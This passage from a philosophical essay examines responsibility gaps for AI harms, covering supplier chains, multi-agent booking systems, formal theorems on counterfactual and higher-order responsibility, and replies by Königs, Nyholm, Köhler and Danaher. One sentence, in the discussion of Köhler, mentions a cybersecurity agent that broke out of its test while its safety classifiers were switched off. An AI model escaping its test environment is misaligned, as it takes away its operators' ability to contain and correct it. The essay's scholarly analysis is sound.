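Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a contributor cannot see the rest of the chain. A company usually knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those businesses deal with, but often nobody further away. A fault can affect contributors well beyond that point. If the data supplier's staff labelled the old letters by looking only at the priority box, the model might learn to ignore the word "urgent" elsewhere. The hospital would notice only that some patients were waiting too long, and would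 have trouble finding out why.

The contributors also differ in power. A large provider hardly depends on any one customer, but a customer may be unable to operate without the provider and has to accept its standard contract. Cobbe and colleagues exclude from responsibility those whose supporting services do not meaningfully affect the outcome. This probably excuses the hosting company, unless it replaced the model with another version without telling anyone.

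They conclude that in many cases no one knows and controls enough of both production and use to assess the risks reliably. This seems too pessimistic about the hospital. It could run the finished agent on 3,000 of its own old letters and count the urgent ones that the agent filed as routine, without knowing how the model was trained. A hospital that skipped this test could not excuse itself by saying that it could not have known about the fault.

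However, the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed something that affected the agent. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers update their models regularly and that customers may lack the information or capacity to reassess them. If a supplier doesn't tell the hospital about an update, the supplier is more to blame for a new fault that the hospital misses, and the hospital is less so.

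### An agent that chooses other agents

In the example so far, the same six contributors take part in every booking. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a supply chain can also vary with the data. One service may detect a face in a video and send it to a second service for identification, and the result may trigger an alert from a third. It may be impossible to tell exactly who is involved until after the outcome.

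A multi-agent system can make the chain vary much more. Suppose the application firm installs a coordinating agent that splits each booking into reading the letter, ranking its urgency and finding a slot. For each of these three tasks, it chooses among ten agents from different firms by current price and speed. This gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible chains. If the coordinating agent used them equally often, a test on 3,000 letters would try each chain only about three times.

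Now suppose that one ranking agent uses 1 for the most urgent cases, while one slot-finding agent treats 1 as the least urgent. Each works as its maker intended, and separate tests would find nothing wrong. The coordinating agent would pair them in one booking in 100, or about nine of the hospital's 900 daily bookings. Any urgent patient among those nine would go to the back of the queue.

The hospital no longer knows who will handle a letter, so it cannot vet them or agree terms in advance. The firm behind the ranking agent may not know that its numbers go to this slot-finding agent, or even that they concern patients. Either firm could fix the mismatch by changing its scale, but neither has a reason to.

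It may also be hard to reconstruct afterwards what happened. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), each agent in such a system keeps its own records in its own format, with no shared label to link records of the same decision. The reasons for allowing an action may exist only in instructions and working text that the agents discard when the task is finished. An investigator can then learn from a log that the coordinating agent sent a letter to a certain firm, but not why it was allowed to. The coordinating agent has nominal authority over the others but sees little of how they reach their results, and the other agents lack the wider context.

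Solozobov proposes that every agent record the task it received, the limits of its authority, the rules it checked, the tasks it passed on and its result, with labels linking these records. He expects this to work only if all the agents can keep compatible records, which firms that sell access to closed systems may not allow. Without such records, he argues, it is "structurally impossible" to attribute responsibility, however few agents are involved. He derives this claim from his framework and has not tested it.

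The claim of impossibility is too strong. Even though missing records may make it impossible to tell which agent misread the urgency of a letter, we can still tell who put the system into service. The application firm decided to let software choose the contributors. It could have approved a short list of agents, required them all to use the same urgency scale, and excluded any that kept no records. The firm had reason to take these precautions because programmers have long known that connected systems can use different units and scales.

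The firm has less control if the agents it approves can recruit other agents on their own, because it may not know who did the work. It can still forbid such recruitment, and if it doesn't, it is responsible for that choice.

### One developer alone

Since so many failures come from divided knowledge and control, the responsibility gap might just be the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that the gap reduces either to that problem or to the question of whether a collective can be a responsible agent. But Coeckelbergh treats a lack of control over machines and a large number of contributors as separate problems.

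Llorca Albareda thinks the answer depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. *Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, considers three views. If the system is a moral agent that can be responsible, we should understand it in terms of responsible collective agency. If it is a moral agent that cannot be responsible, or is not a moral agent at all, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. He still thinks AI adds something new, because people can now be responsible for huge databases and the criteria used in training, and AI systems are so numerous and widespread.

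The reduction fits many practical cases. The empty priority box and the mismatched scales caused harm because different parties held different pieces of information. Even Matthias's lift and robot dog came from manufacturers with many employees.

Suppose a retired engineer builds a robot to look after her own garden. She writes the learning program herself, and the robot gathers all its data on her lawn. It then injures a neighbour with a movement that no careful person would have thought to guard against. She has nobody to share the responsibility with. If she is blameless, it is because she could not have foreseen that kind of movement, which is the excuse Matthias described.

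The engineer arguably did not work alone, since she bought the motors and probably used other people's software, but the people who made these matter only if they knew or controlled something relevant. We can check this by imagining one person with the combined knowledge and powers of everyone who contributed. In the case of the empty box, that person would have foreseen the trouble and could have prevented it, so dividing the knowledge among several firms created the problem. In the garden, that person would have been as surprised as the engineer was.

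Another reply is to count the robot as a second contributor. If the robot is an agent but cannot be responsible, calling this a problem of many hands only renames the problem, because the engineer still could not have foreseen the movement and there is nobody else to blame. If the robot can be responsible, perhaps it and the engineer form a responsible collective, but few people would consider a garden robot part of such a collective.

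The engineer is therefore a counterexample to the reduction, but a narrow one, because few developers work alone and a careful developer could have described most harms in advance. When a company says that nobody could have foreseen what its system did, the first thing to check is whether a supplier or customer already knew the fact the company lacked.

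## Formal tests for missing and shared responsibility

Logicians and philosophers have tried to use calculation instead of judgement to settle questions such as whether the hospital or its suppliers could have prevented the delay. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call a party *counterfactually responsible* for a harm if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the other parties did.

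This definition of counterfactual responsibility comes from the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise, which Harry Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black was meant to refute. The definition is also a poor guide to blame. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that was too heavy to stop in time hit his car from behind. The uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on, and the lorry driver could not have avoided it, so only the uncle is counterfactually responsible, yet few people would blame him for braking. The definition is best treated as a strict version of the control condition, which does not settle who was at fault.

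### Two checks on one agent

In an example that Jiang and Naumov borrow from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, two factories stand on a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it.

| | Factory B pollutes | Factory B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory A pollutes** | Fish die | Fish live |
| **Factory A does not** | Fish live | Fish live |

If both pollute, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish alone. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility.

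Their other table concerns clemency. In many US states, a death row prisoner receives clemency only if the clemency board and the governor both support it.

| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
|---|---|---|
| **Board does not support** | Executed | Executed |
| **Board supports** | Executed | Spared |

Suppose the board and the governor both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have guaranteed his survival, since the other might still have refused. So neither is counterfactually responsible, and there is a responsibility gap.

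The same two patterns can arise when a developer and a deployer check an AI agent. Suppose the developer of the booking agent can test whether it overlooks the word "urgent" and fix the fault, while the hospital can have a clerk search each day's letters for that word. Either check is enough to prevent a late scan. In a different design, the developer can make the agent mark letters it is unsure about, and the hospital can have a clerk read the marked letters. Both checks are then needed, because the marks are useless if nobody reads the marked letters, and a clerk cannot read nine hundred unmarked letters a day.

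| Developer | Hospital | Either check is enough | Both checks are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Checks | No delay | No delay |
| Checks | Skips | No delay | Delay, no one responsible |
| Skips | Checks | No delay | Delay, no one responsible |
| Skips | Skips | Delay, both responsible | Delay, no one responsible |

The table assumes that neither party knows what the other has done.

Jiang and Naumov consider diffusion undesirable in general, because each party may leave the work to the other and then blame the other if harm occurs. But adding a second check that can catch the fault on its own also makes the harm rarer. If the developer and the hospital each skip their check 10% of the time, independently, a fault gets past both only 1% of the time. Two checks are worse than a single check with a 10% failure rate only if relying on each other makes both parties skip more than about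 32% of the time, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. The design with the gap, where both checks are needed to stop the fault, is more dangerous, because parties who each skip 10% of the time let the fault through 19% of the time.

### Deciding in order

Sometimes a gap disappears if the parties act one after another and each knows what the earlier ones did. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men. The team is disqualified unless Ann's costume is the same colour as at least one of the men's. If all three choose without consulting, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible for a disqualification. If Ann chooses last, she can match one of the men, so she alone is responsible. If she chooses first, each man can match her, so both men are responsible, which is diffusion rather than a gap.

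Acting in order removes the gap here because the last person to act can still put things right. In the clemency case, nobody can do so once the first party has refused. The board usually decides first. If it supports clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible, but if the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it and the gap remains. Similarly, if the developer marks the uncertain letters and the hospital knows this but does not read them, the hospital is responsible for the delay. If the developer never marks them, no one is responsible for the delay.

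That last result seems wrong, since the developer skipped a check that the hospital depended on. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, address such cases by asking who could have prevented the gap. Had the developer marked the letters, the hospital would have been responsible for any delay that followed. The developer is therefore "second-order" responsible, which means it is responsible for the fact that no one is responsible for the harm. Their example is a conference chair who assigns nobody to review a paper. They prove that if each party acts once, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at some level, and the number of levels needed never exceeds the number of parties.

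In theory, this closes every gap, but it makes responsibility depend heavily on the order in which the parties decide. Suppose the hospital had to decide on staffing before the developer decided whether to mark letters, and both did nothing. The hospital would then be second-order responsible and the developer would not, even though each behaved as before.

### Decisive power

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what happened at earlier steps. They prove that a procedure for such decisions never leaves a responsibility gap if and only if, however it unfolds, there is a step at which one party can guarantee either answer. They call this an "elected dictatorship" because the earlier steps may determine who gets this power. In one example, a dean may decide a matter herself or pass it to a committee of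 three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can settle the vote alone, but the dean is responsible for every result because she could have decided otherwise at the start.

Naumov and Tao require a responsible party for every outcome, including the harmless ones, so the theorem is less alarming than the word "dictatorship" suggests. Under the rule they describe for launching American Minuteman missiles, the President must give the order and two officers must turn their keys together. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. The gaps arise only when nothing is launched, because no one of them could have guaranteed a launch, so they don't matter to someone worried only about wrongful launches. The pollution example also always has a responsible party when the fish die, though neither factory alone can decide whether they do.

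The theorem matters more when either choice can do harm. The booking agent may delay some patients, and keeping slower or less accurate clerks may delay others. If the hospital wants someone to be responsible whichever option is chosen, it has to give one person the power to make that choice at some step.

With three options, preventing a responsibility gap no longer requires anyone to have decisive power. Suppose the hospital's doctors reject one of three booking systems and its managers choose between the remaining two. The managers could always have avoided the system they chose, so there is never a gap, even though nobody could choose freely among all three.

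A matching result in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that when two parties act in turn with full information, they can avoid ever sharing responsibility only if one of them has the power to decide everything. With more parties, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship. In the US system, if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override it, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since each could have made it law. A hospital that insisted on at most one responsible party for every outcome, good or bad, would therefore have to give up many useful arrangements in which one party can correct another.

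Full information is a demanding assumption. If Bob draws one of two straws from Alice's hand, he could draw the long one, but he does not know which it is, so it would be odd to blame him for drawing the short one. A manager who can veto any booking may be in the same position if a coordinating agent chooses the other agents and she cannot see what they did. She could prevent a late scan, but she does not know which booking to veto.

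### Why checking for gaps is hard

If two parties have two options each, a table of their combined choices has four cells. With thirty parties, it has 2^30, or more than a billion. A designer can describe such a system much more briefly with a logical formula, but then has to work out from the formula whether there is a responsibility gap.

To rule out a responsibility gap, one must show that *for every* combination of choices that ends in harm, *there is* a party with an action that would have prevented the harm *for every* choice the later parties could make. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is Π₃-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem with the same three-layered pattern. Ruling out diffusion involves only two layers and is Π₂-complete. Showing that every harm has exactly one responsible party is also Π₂-complete, which surprised Jiang and Naumov because that task includes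 ruling out gaps.

They conclude that no procedure can do these checks efficiently in every case. This relies on the standard assumption that P does not equal NP, roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to verify. The hospital's six contributors, with one yes-or-no choice each, have only 64 combinations, which a laptop can try almost instantly. The difficulty matters more in a system where software recruits dozens of agents. A designer can avoid the need for these checks by giving the last party to act the information and power to stop any harmful action.

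### A weaker test

If a board and a governor both refuse clemency to an innocent prisoner, most people would probably say that both are responsible for his death. Both are also responsible under the definition Braham and van Hees use in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018). A person is responsible for an outcome if she could act autonomously, her conduct was a cause of the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. She can be responsible even if she could not have guaranteed that the outcome would be prevented.

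For causation they use the same test as Porter and colleagues, known as NESS: an act is a cause if it was a "necessary element of a sufficient set" of actual conditions. In the clemency case:

1. The board's refusal was enough for the execution by itself, so it forms a sufficient set with one element.
2. Without the refusal that set is empty, and an empty set is not enough for anything. The refusal was therefore a cause.
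3. The board could have supported clemency, and then it would not have contributed to the execution.
4. The same reasoning applies to the governor, so both are responsible.

When both checks on the booking agent are needed and the developer and the hospital each skip theirs, both are responsible for the delay. If only the hospital skips its check, it alone is responsible. These answers seem more sensible than the gaps in the table above, and they do not depend on who acted first.

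The test's weakness is that it leaves "sufficient" undefined, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out. The board's refusal leads to an execution only if prison staff carry it out. If we add the staff's acts to the set, those acts become causes too, and we need another reason to treat the board differently. Braham and van Hees (2009) acknowledged a similar difficulty. If a man promises to water his neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies, his omission is a cause of its death, but by the same reasoning so is the Queen of England's. They exclude the Queen by leaving her out of the model, so whoever builds the model makes part of the judgement by choosing whom to include.

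The test also does not measure how responsible each party is. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) calculate degrees of responsibility for a system that keeps tamper-evident records of the commands AI agents and robots send one another. In simple cases, the degree is one divided by the number of acts that would have had to change to avert the harm. When both the board and the governor refuse, two acts would have had to change, so each has a degree of 1/2. When both factories pollute, changing one act would have been enough, so each has a degree of 1, and the degrees add up to 2. Du and Chen stress that the degrees are not shares of a total. They treat the degrees as measures of causal involvement only, and find a party culpable only if it also breached a duty.

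### Voids that remain

Even under the weaker test, sometimes no one is responsible. Braham and van Hees call this a *responsibility void*. For example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. They go to different ones and miss each other. Neither had an option that made this less likely, so neither is responsible.

The mismatched urgency scales in the hospital's multi-agent system could produce the same result. If both scales are equally common and the two firms know nothing about each other, neither firm can reduce the risk of a mismatch by changing its own scale.

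But the void among the friends exists only because the model begins after they forgot to agree on a place. It disappears if the model includes their earlier conversation, when either of them could have asked where to meet. Likewise, the void over the urgency scales disappears if the model includes the application firm, which could have required a common scale. An investigator should check whether the model starts too late before accepting that a void exists.

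Braham and van Hees also prove that a procedure must let one person force any outcome if it has at least three possible outcomes, never leaves a void for any feature of an outcome, and always makes everyone who is responsible at all responsible for the same features. They think institutions should avoid both such a dictator and voids, so they accept that different people will be responsible for different features, which they call fragmentation.

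In their example, a committee chooses among Ben and Alice, who work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The votes are tied, and the chairman picks Ben. Someone who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring a man. Someone who voted for Charlie is responsible for hiring a man but not for the new colleague's field.

Braham and van Hees worry that fragmentation makes people's responsibility harder to compare and the comparison easier to dispute. For AI systems, this drawback seems minor. A developer can be responsible for a model that misreads letters and a hospital for not monitoring its calendar, so each knows what to change.

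### An impossibility theorem for loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some combinations of people and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They give each person and agent a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome and lay down four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those who causally affect the outcome can have a share.
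- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share can exceed the probability that they could have given the outcome in advance, knowing their own action.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must reach some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents react to one another. In the paper's medical example, a diagnostic model passes its findings to a second model that recommends treatment. A physician reviews the recommendation, and her updates go back to the diagnostic model.

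Each AI agent has a score between 0 and 1 for how much it acts outside its supervisor's approval, and another for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The agent's autonomy is the product of the two scores. Let Λ be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no human or machine in the loop can foresee an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because everyone's prediction depends on agents whose behaviour is partly hidden from them.

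The theorem follows in a few steps. Consider an outcome that only the *k* members of the loop can affect. By attributability, only they can have shares. By the foreseeability bound, each share is at most 1 − Λ, so

total responsibility assigned ≤ *k* × (1 − Λ).

Completeness requires the shares to total 1, which is impossible when *k* × (1 − Λ) is less than 1, or equivalently when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*k*. For a loop of three, this threshold is 2/3. If the autonomy is 0.8, each share is at most 0.2, so at most 0.6 of the responsibility can be assigned and at least 0.4 is left over. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

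Systems without such loops are exempt, such as one in which officials review an AI system's output but the AI does not respond to them. Tibebu and Shemtaga's medical example has an autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold, and their trading firm example has 0.621, just below it. They chose these numbers for illustration. A tenth of the responsibility becomes unassignable only when they raise the trading agents' autonomy to 0.70. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which confirms that the formulas are consistent with one another but not that real systems behave this way.

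### Testing the axioms

The foreseeability bound gives strange results even in cases without any AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of crashing on her way home, and she crashes into a parked car. She was the only person involved, but the bound limits her share of the responsibility to 1% and assigns the other 99% to no one. Almost everyone would hold her fully responsible.

Under the bound, the knowledge condition caps responsibility, so less likely harms carry less of it. Philosophers usually treat the condition as one that a person either meets or does not, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* does. On most views, the driver meets it by knowing that drunk driving causes crashes.

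Tibebu and Shemtaga support the bound by citing the idea that liability should be proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But the bound uses a different probability. The chance of a crash was 1% before the journey, whereas the chance that the driver caused the crash, once it has happened, is close to 100%.

A plausible defense of the cap is that taking a small risk is less blameworthy than taking a large one. But then the number measures how much blame a person deserves, and there is no reason why different people's blame should add up to 1. The foreseeability bound and completeness seem to apply to two different quantities, and much of the contradiction comes from using one number for both.

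Completeness, the requirement that shares of responsibility sum to one, is doubtful even by itself. Under joint liability, courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm, so two defendants' shares add up to 2. This violates the requirement, although Tibebu and Shemtaga mention joint liability in support of completeness because it leaves no part of the harm unassigned. Du and Chen's degrees of responsibility also violate the requirement. Braham and van Hees use "completeness" for the much weaker requirement that at least one person be responsible for each outcome.

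The claim about foresight has a further problem, because difficulty in predicting what an agent will do does not imply a limit on the probability of the harm. Suppose the booking agent picks one of ten free slots in a way that looks random to everyone, and nine are too late for an urgent patient. Anyone can foresee with 90% probability that the patient will wait too long, even without being able to predict the slot.

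Adding people to the loop can also remove the contradiction, even though nobody can foresee the harm any better. With an autonomy of 0.8, two extra clerks would turn the loop of three into a loop of five and raise the limit from 0.6 to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the members' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. That assumption can easily fail, as the drunk driver's case shows.

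They also state that more transparency or auditing cannot solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. This is true largely by definition, because a transparency tool that helps a physician understand what an agent believes also lowers the agent's autonomy score, which may bring the system below the threshold. Such tools could therefore help in practice.

The theorem still shows that two attractive rules can conflict. One limits each contributor's share of a harm to what that contributor could foresee, and the other requires the shares to cover the whole harm. Both rules cannot be met if each contributor could foresee the harm only slightly. Suppose the hospital's suppliers signed a contract under which each would pay a percentage of any loss equal to the probability it had assigned to that loss beforehand. Three firms that each foresaw a 20% chance would together pay 60% of the patient's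 loss, and the patient would bear the other 40% unless the contract named someone else to pay it.

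## Arguments that there is no gap, or that it does little harm

Philosophers have replied to Matthias that someone may still be responsible for the harm learning machines cause, even if the machines are hard to predict, and that it may not matter much if no one is. Others would drop the idea of a responsibility gap and ask who should have had more control.

### Someone is responsible after all

Responsibility is easiest to assign when someone has been careless. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle by herself. She cannot predict what it will do, but she sends it out without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle is. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer pointed out in 2017 that careless users of such machines are also blameworthy.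 Königs reports that they describe a gap as a case in which it is "surely appropriate" to hold somebody responsible but our everyday practices pick out nobody, and that they deny such cases arise.

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) treats harms that happen even though everyone was careful as accidents. If someone was careless, that person is responsible. But if the risk was low and everyone took due care, it is right that no one is responsible, just as when any other tool fails.

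Defenders of the gap can object to the second half of this by returning to the comparison with a human clerk, whom we would blame for the booking agent's mistake. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the comparison an "anthropomorphic mistake". They think a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, whom we do not blame, than an adult. Königs adds that the comparison is too vague, since a human who did the same thing would be blameworthy only in some circumstances. For example, a clerk might be blameless if her manager had told her to go by the priority box alone. The comparison may explain why the patient looks for a culprit, but it does not show that there should be one.

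Several philosophers look for a responsible person among those who command or supervise the machine, much as we often look to the parents when a young child does damage.

In 2019 Himmelreich argued that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control and that a gap would be a problem, but he denies that the commander lacks control. On his account, it is enough that the harm depends on the commander's order in the actual situation and in relevantly similar ones. The order need not mention the harm. A commander who can choose whether to deploy the weapon, and who puts civilians at risk only by deploying it, may therefore have enough control even though the weapon picks its own targets. One of his examples is a killer who does not determine which of two people will die. The killer is responsible for the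 death even if he hoped the other person would be the victim.

An officer who orders the use of an autonomous weapon may be less clearly responsible than this killer. The weapon might harm civilians in only one deployment out of a hundred, so the harm does not reliably follow the order, and the officer controls only whether to take the risk. One could then hold him directly responsible for the deployment but only derivatively responsible for the deaths. Himmelreich replies that all responsibility is derivative on theories that trace it back to an earlier choice, so this distinction has little to do with autonomous weapons. His reply seems right, since a drunk driver is likewise to blame for a crash even if it was unlikely. But Himmelreich deliberately leaves aside the knowledge condition for responsibility, so an officer who had no reason to expect civilian deaths might still have an excuse.

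In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) asks how independently automated systems act. Someone who uses a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does, so unpredictability alone cannot create a gap. Nyholm thinks a gap would require a machine that acts on its own. Self-driving cars and military robots pursue goals that people set, and people supervise them and can stop or update them, so he sees them as junior partners in a joint activity. If an adult plans and supervises a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun, the adult is responsible even though the child does most of the work. Similarly, a driver who supervises a car on autopilot may be responsible for how it drives, and so may engineers who monitor the car and keep updating its software.

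Köhler agrees about who is responsible in these cases but not about why. The philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account holds that two parties act together only if each intends that *they* do the thing, their plans fit together, and both know this. A car can drive a passenger home without any intention about "us", and the passenger simply uses it. Köhler therefore compares AI systems to working animals such as police dogs. A trainer must train the dog properly and warn its handlers of the dangers, and the handlers must keep it from hurting bystanders. If a dog and a randomly behaving machine each had a 5% chance of injuring someone, he sees no moral difference between using the dog and using the machine. He expects the duties of AI designers to be stricter than those of dog trainers, because designers have much more control over what they make.

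Köhler's version can also handle a system that has escaped supervision. When Hilbert's cybersecurity agent broke out of its test, it was hardly taking part in a joint activity with its operator. But the operator had chosen to run it with its safety classifiers off, and people who use dangerous instruments have to take precautions. Nyholm accepts that real gaps could arise if people lost control of machines they could neither stop nor update. On Köhler's view, even then we should ask whether someone was reckless to start the machine.

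A more serious difficulty for Nyholm is that a machine may have several supervisors. He suggests asking who can stop a car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands roughly how it works. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, points out that these may be four different people. If a passenger chooses the grocery store and the car company's software chooses the route, each works with the car but not with the other. Nyholm admits that it can be very hard to say who is most responsible in such a case, though he does not doubt that someone is.

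De Jong replies that blaming each person a little may not add up to the blame that the harm calls for. This reply depends on every harm having a fixed total of blame to share out, which Thompson's view of degrees of responsibility gives us reason to doubt. Difficulty in ranking several responsible people is a problem of many hands, but it is not by itself a responsibility gap.

Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as two possibilities. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target either, the demand for someone to blame is illegitimate, so there is still no gap.

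This argument proves too much, because it applies to every harm, with or without AI, and would rule out gaps even if companies arranged their work so that no employee ever knew enough to be at fault. Tigard could plausibly answer that someone in such a company would be responsible for the arrangement, but we would have to establish that by investigating what people there knew and did. Tigard also suggests that some machines might bear some kinds of responsibility. We might, for instance, criticise a booking agent and correct it, but that does little for the patient unless a person also explains the mistake to her and someone pays.

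### Whether a gap would matter

Königs does not rule out gaps, but he puts two challenges to people who worry about them. One is to describe when a gap occurs. Using an autonomous machine does not excuse carelessness or malice, so those who claim there is a gap must find conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is innocent with an autonomous one.

The example of the retired engineer with the garden robot may meet this challenge. She could have worked out everything an ordinary mower would do in advance, so failing to guard against a dangerous movement would have been careless. The same failure can be innocent when a robot develops new movements on the lawn. She would still have to take other precautions, such as limiting the robot's speed and force, so the range of such cases is narrow.

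Königs also challenges others to explain what would be bad about a gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs distinguishes three incentives that a gap might remove: blame, a moral duty to compensate the victim, and punishment. He argues that all three still apply to careless people, because gaps arise only when people have been careful. An engineer tempted to skip a test therefore has as much reason as before to run it. Königs also doubts that making blameless people pay for harm they have caused is always unjust, so a victim might receive compensation even when no one is to blame.

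This answer works less well if nobody knows how much care is enough. According to de Jong, John Danaher argued in 2016 that machine learning makes the standard of care hard to interpret. A firm unsure whether 300 test letters are enough may choose 300 because it is cheaper, and later say it acted reasonably. Königs could reply that this is a reason to set a clearer standard, but until someone does, the incentive to be careful is weaker than he suggests.

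Small faults are another problem for Königs. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a hypothetical ship that sinks after routine but sloppy maintenance, on an approved route that is riskier than the alternatives. Crew members die, and despite the carelessness, on traditional accounts no person or group is fully responsible for so much harm. Königs sets such cases aside by assuming that a gap cancels responsibility completely and by leaving out the problem of many hands. His argument therefore shows that people still have reason to avoid serious carelessness, but it gives less assurance about many small lapses that each deserve only mild blame.

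Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. But Königs uses a weaker definition, on which a gap exists when a system's autonomy leaves no one responsible for what it does. He notes that if a gap by definition required that someone ought to be held responsible, he would say that there are no gaps. Accepting Champagne's objection would thus change Königs's wording but not his view of what we should worry about.

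Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for each death, an argument that does not depend on incentives. Königs replies that an army can obey the usual rules of fighting justly whether or not anyone is responsible. It can attack only military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and use the least harmful means available. Requiring a responsible person for every death would be an additional rule, and Königs finds Sparrow's support for it weak. He thinks saving even one life matters more than expressing respect, and that a government can show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence.

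A bereaved family may want to question the people who sent the weapon, and a minute's silence seems a poor substitute for that. This is a demand for accountability, which officers can meet by explaining and justifying their decision, even if none of them deserves blame. If the army refuses to explain, finding somebody culpable would not by itself give the family an answer.

Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2024 that responsibility gaps exist but are neither new nor a problem. In *Find the Gap* (2024), Vallor and Vierkant point to evidence from cognitive science that people also often lack full knowledge and control of what they are doing. They conclude that these shortcomings are not unique to AI, though AI can make them worse.

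An old problem can become serious if it happens more often, as Matthias feared, but the number of harms without a culprit is a bad measure of how serious it is. In the earlier example, clerks misfiled 300 urgent letters in every 100,000 bookings, and the agent would misfile only 100. If all the clerks' mistakes were careless and none of the agent's were anyone's fault, installing the agent would raise the number of delays without a culprit from zero to 100, yet 200 fewer patients would wait too long. Someone who objects to the change must think that having a person to blame is worth those 200 extra delays, or that it brings some other benefit, such as lessons that prevent future mistakes.

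### Tragic choices and the wish to punish

Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome. He defines a tragic choice as one between moral obligations that a person cannot reconcile, so that any decision leaves a moral stain. For example, a doctor may be able to save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. People can persuade themselves that such a choice is not tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Each of these responses has drawbacks. Danaher thinks that passing the choice to a machine can do less psychological and moral harm, but only if we accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result.

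One objection is that somebody has to decide how the machine will choose. If a hospital committee tells a program to save the patient with more years left to live, it has made the tragic choice in advance for every such pair of patients. Danaher concedes that some designs make the burden heavier, and claims only that handing over the choice is sometimes good. It may be easier for a committee to choose a rule than for a doctor to choose between two people in front of her. That is a benefit, but the committee remains responsible for the rule.

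Most AI failures do not involve tragic choices, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome a responsibility gap in those cases. The booking agent, for example, did not have to weigh one patient's legs against another's, and someone could have prevented the delay without wronging anybody.

In 2016 Danaher described a drawback of leaving harms without a culprit, which he called the *retribution gap*. People want someone to be punished for a harm, but there is no appropriate person to punish. De Jong explains that Danaher thinks robots lack the mental and moral capacities that would make them fitting targets, and that it may feel wrong to blame a programmer who could not reasonably have foreseen what the robot did. Liability rules can decide who pays without satisfying the wish for punishment. Making senior managers answer for everything their robots do would provide someone to blame,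 but people may feel that the managers do not deserve so much blame.

Königs hopes that punishing careless people to deter others would satisfy much of this desire for justice. He doubts that retribution is ever morally permissible and sees no reason to cater to the wish for it. But Danaher holds that people do not deserve retribution for mere negligence. If Danaher is right, a harm can create a retribution gap even when we know which engineer was careless, so pointing out that careless people remain responsible does not close the gap.

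The retribution gap also remains even if the demand for a culprit is mistaken, because the gap concerns what people want and not only what they are entitled to. If a court correctly explained that nobody was to blame for the delayed scan, the patient's family might be just as angry and might trust the court less, which is one of Danaher's worries. They might also direct their anger at the booking clerk. These effects would be harmful even if Königs is right that nobody ought to want retribution. Experiments and case studies would be needed to show how common they are.

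### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They argue roughly as follows:

1. In a responsibility gap, an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame.
3. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
4. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame, and the two conditions for a gap can never both hold.

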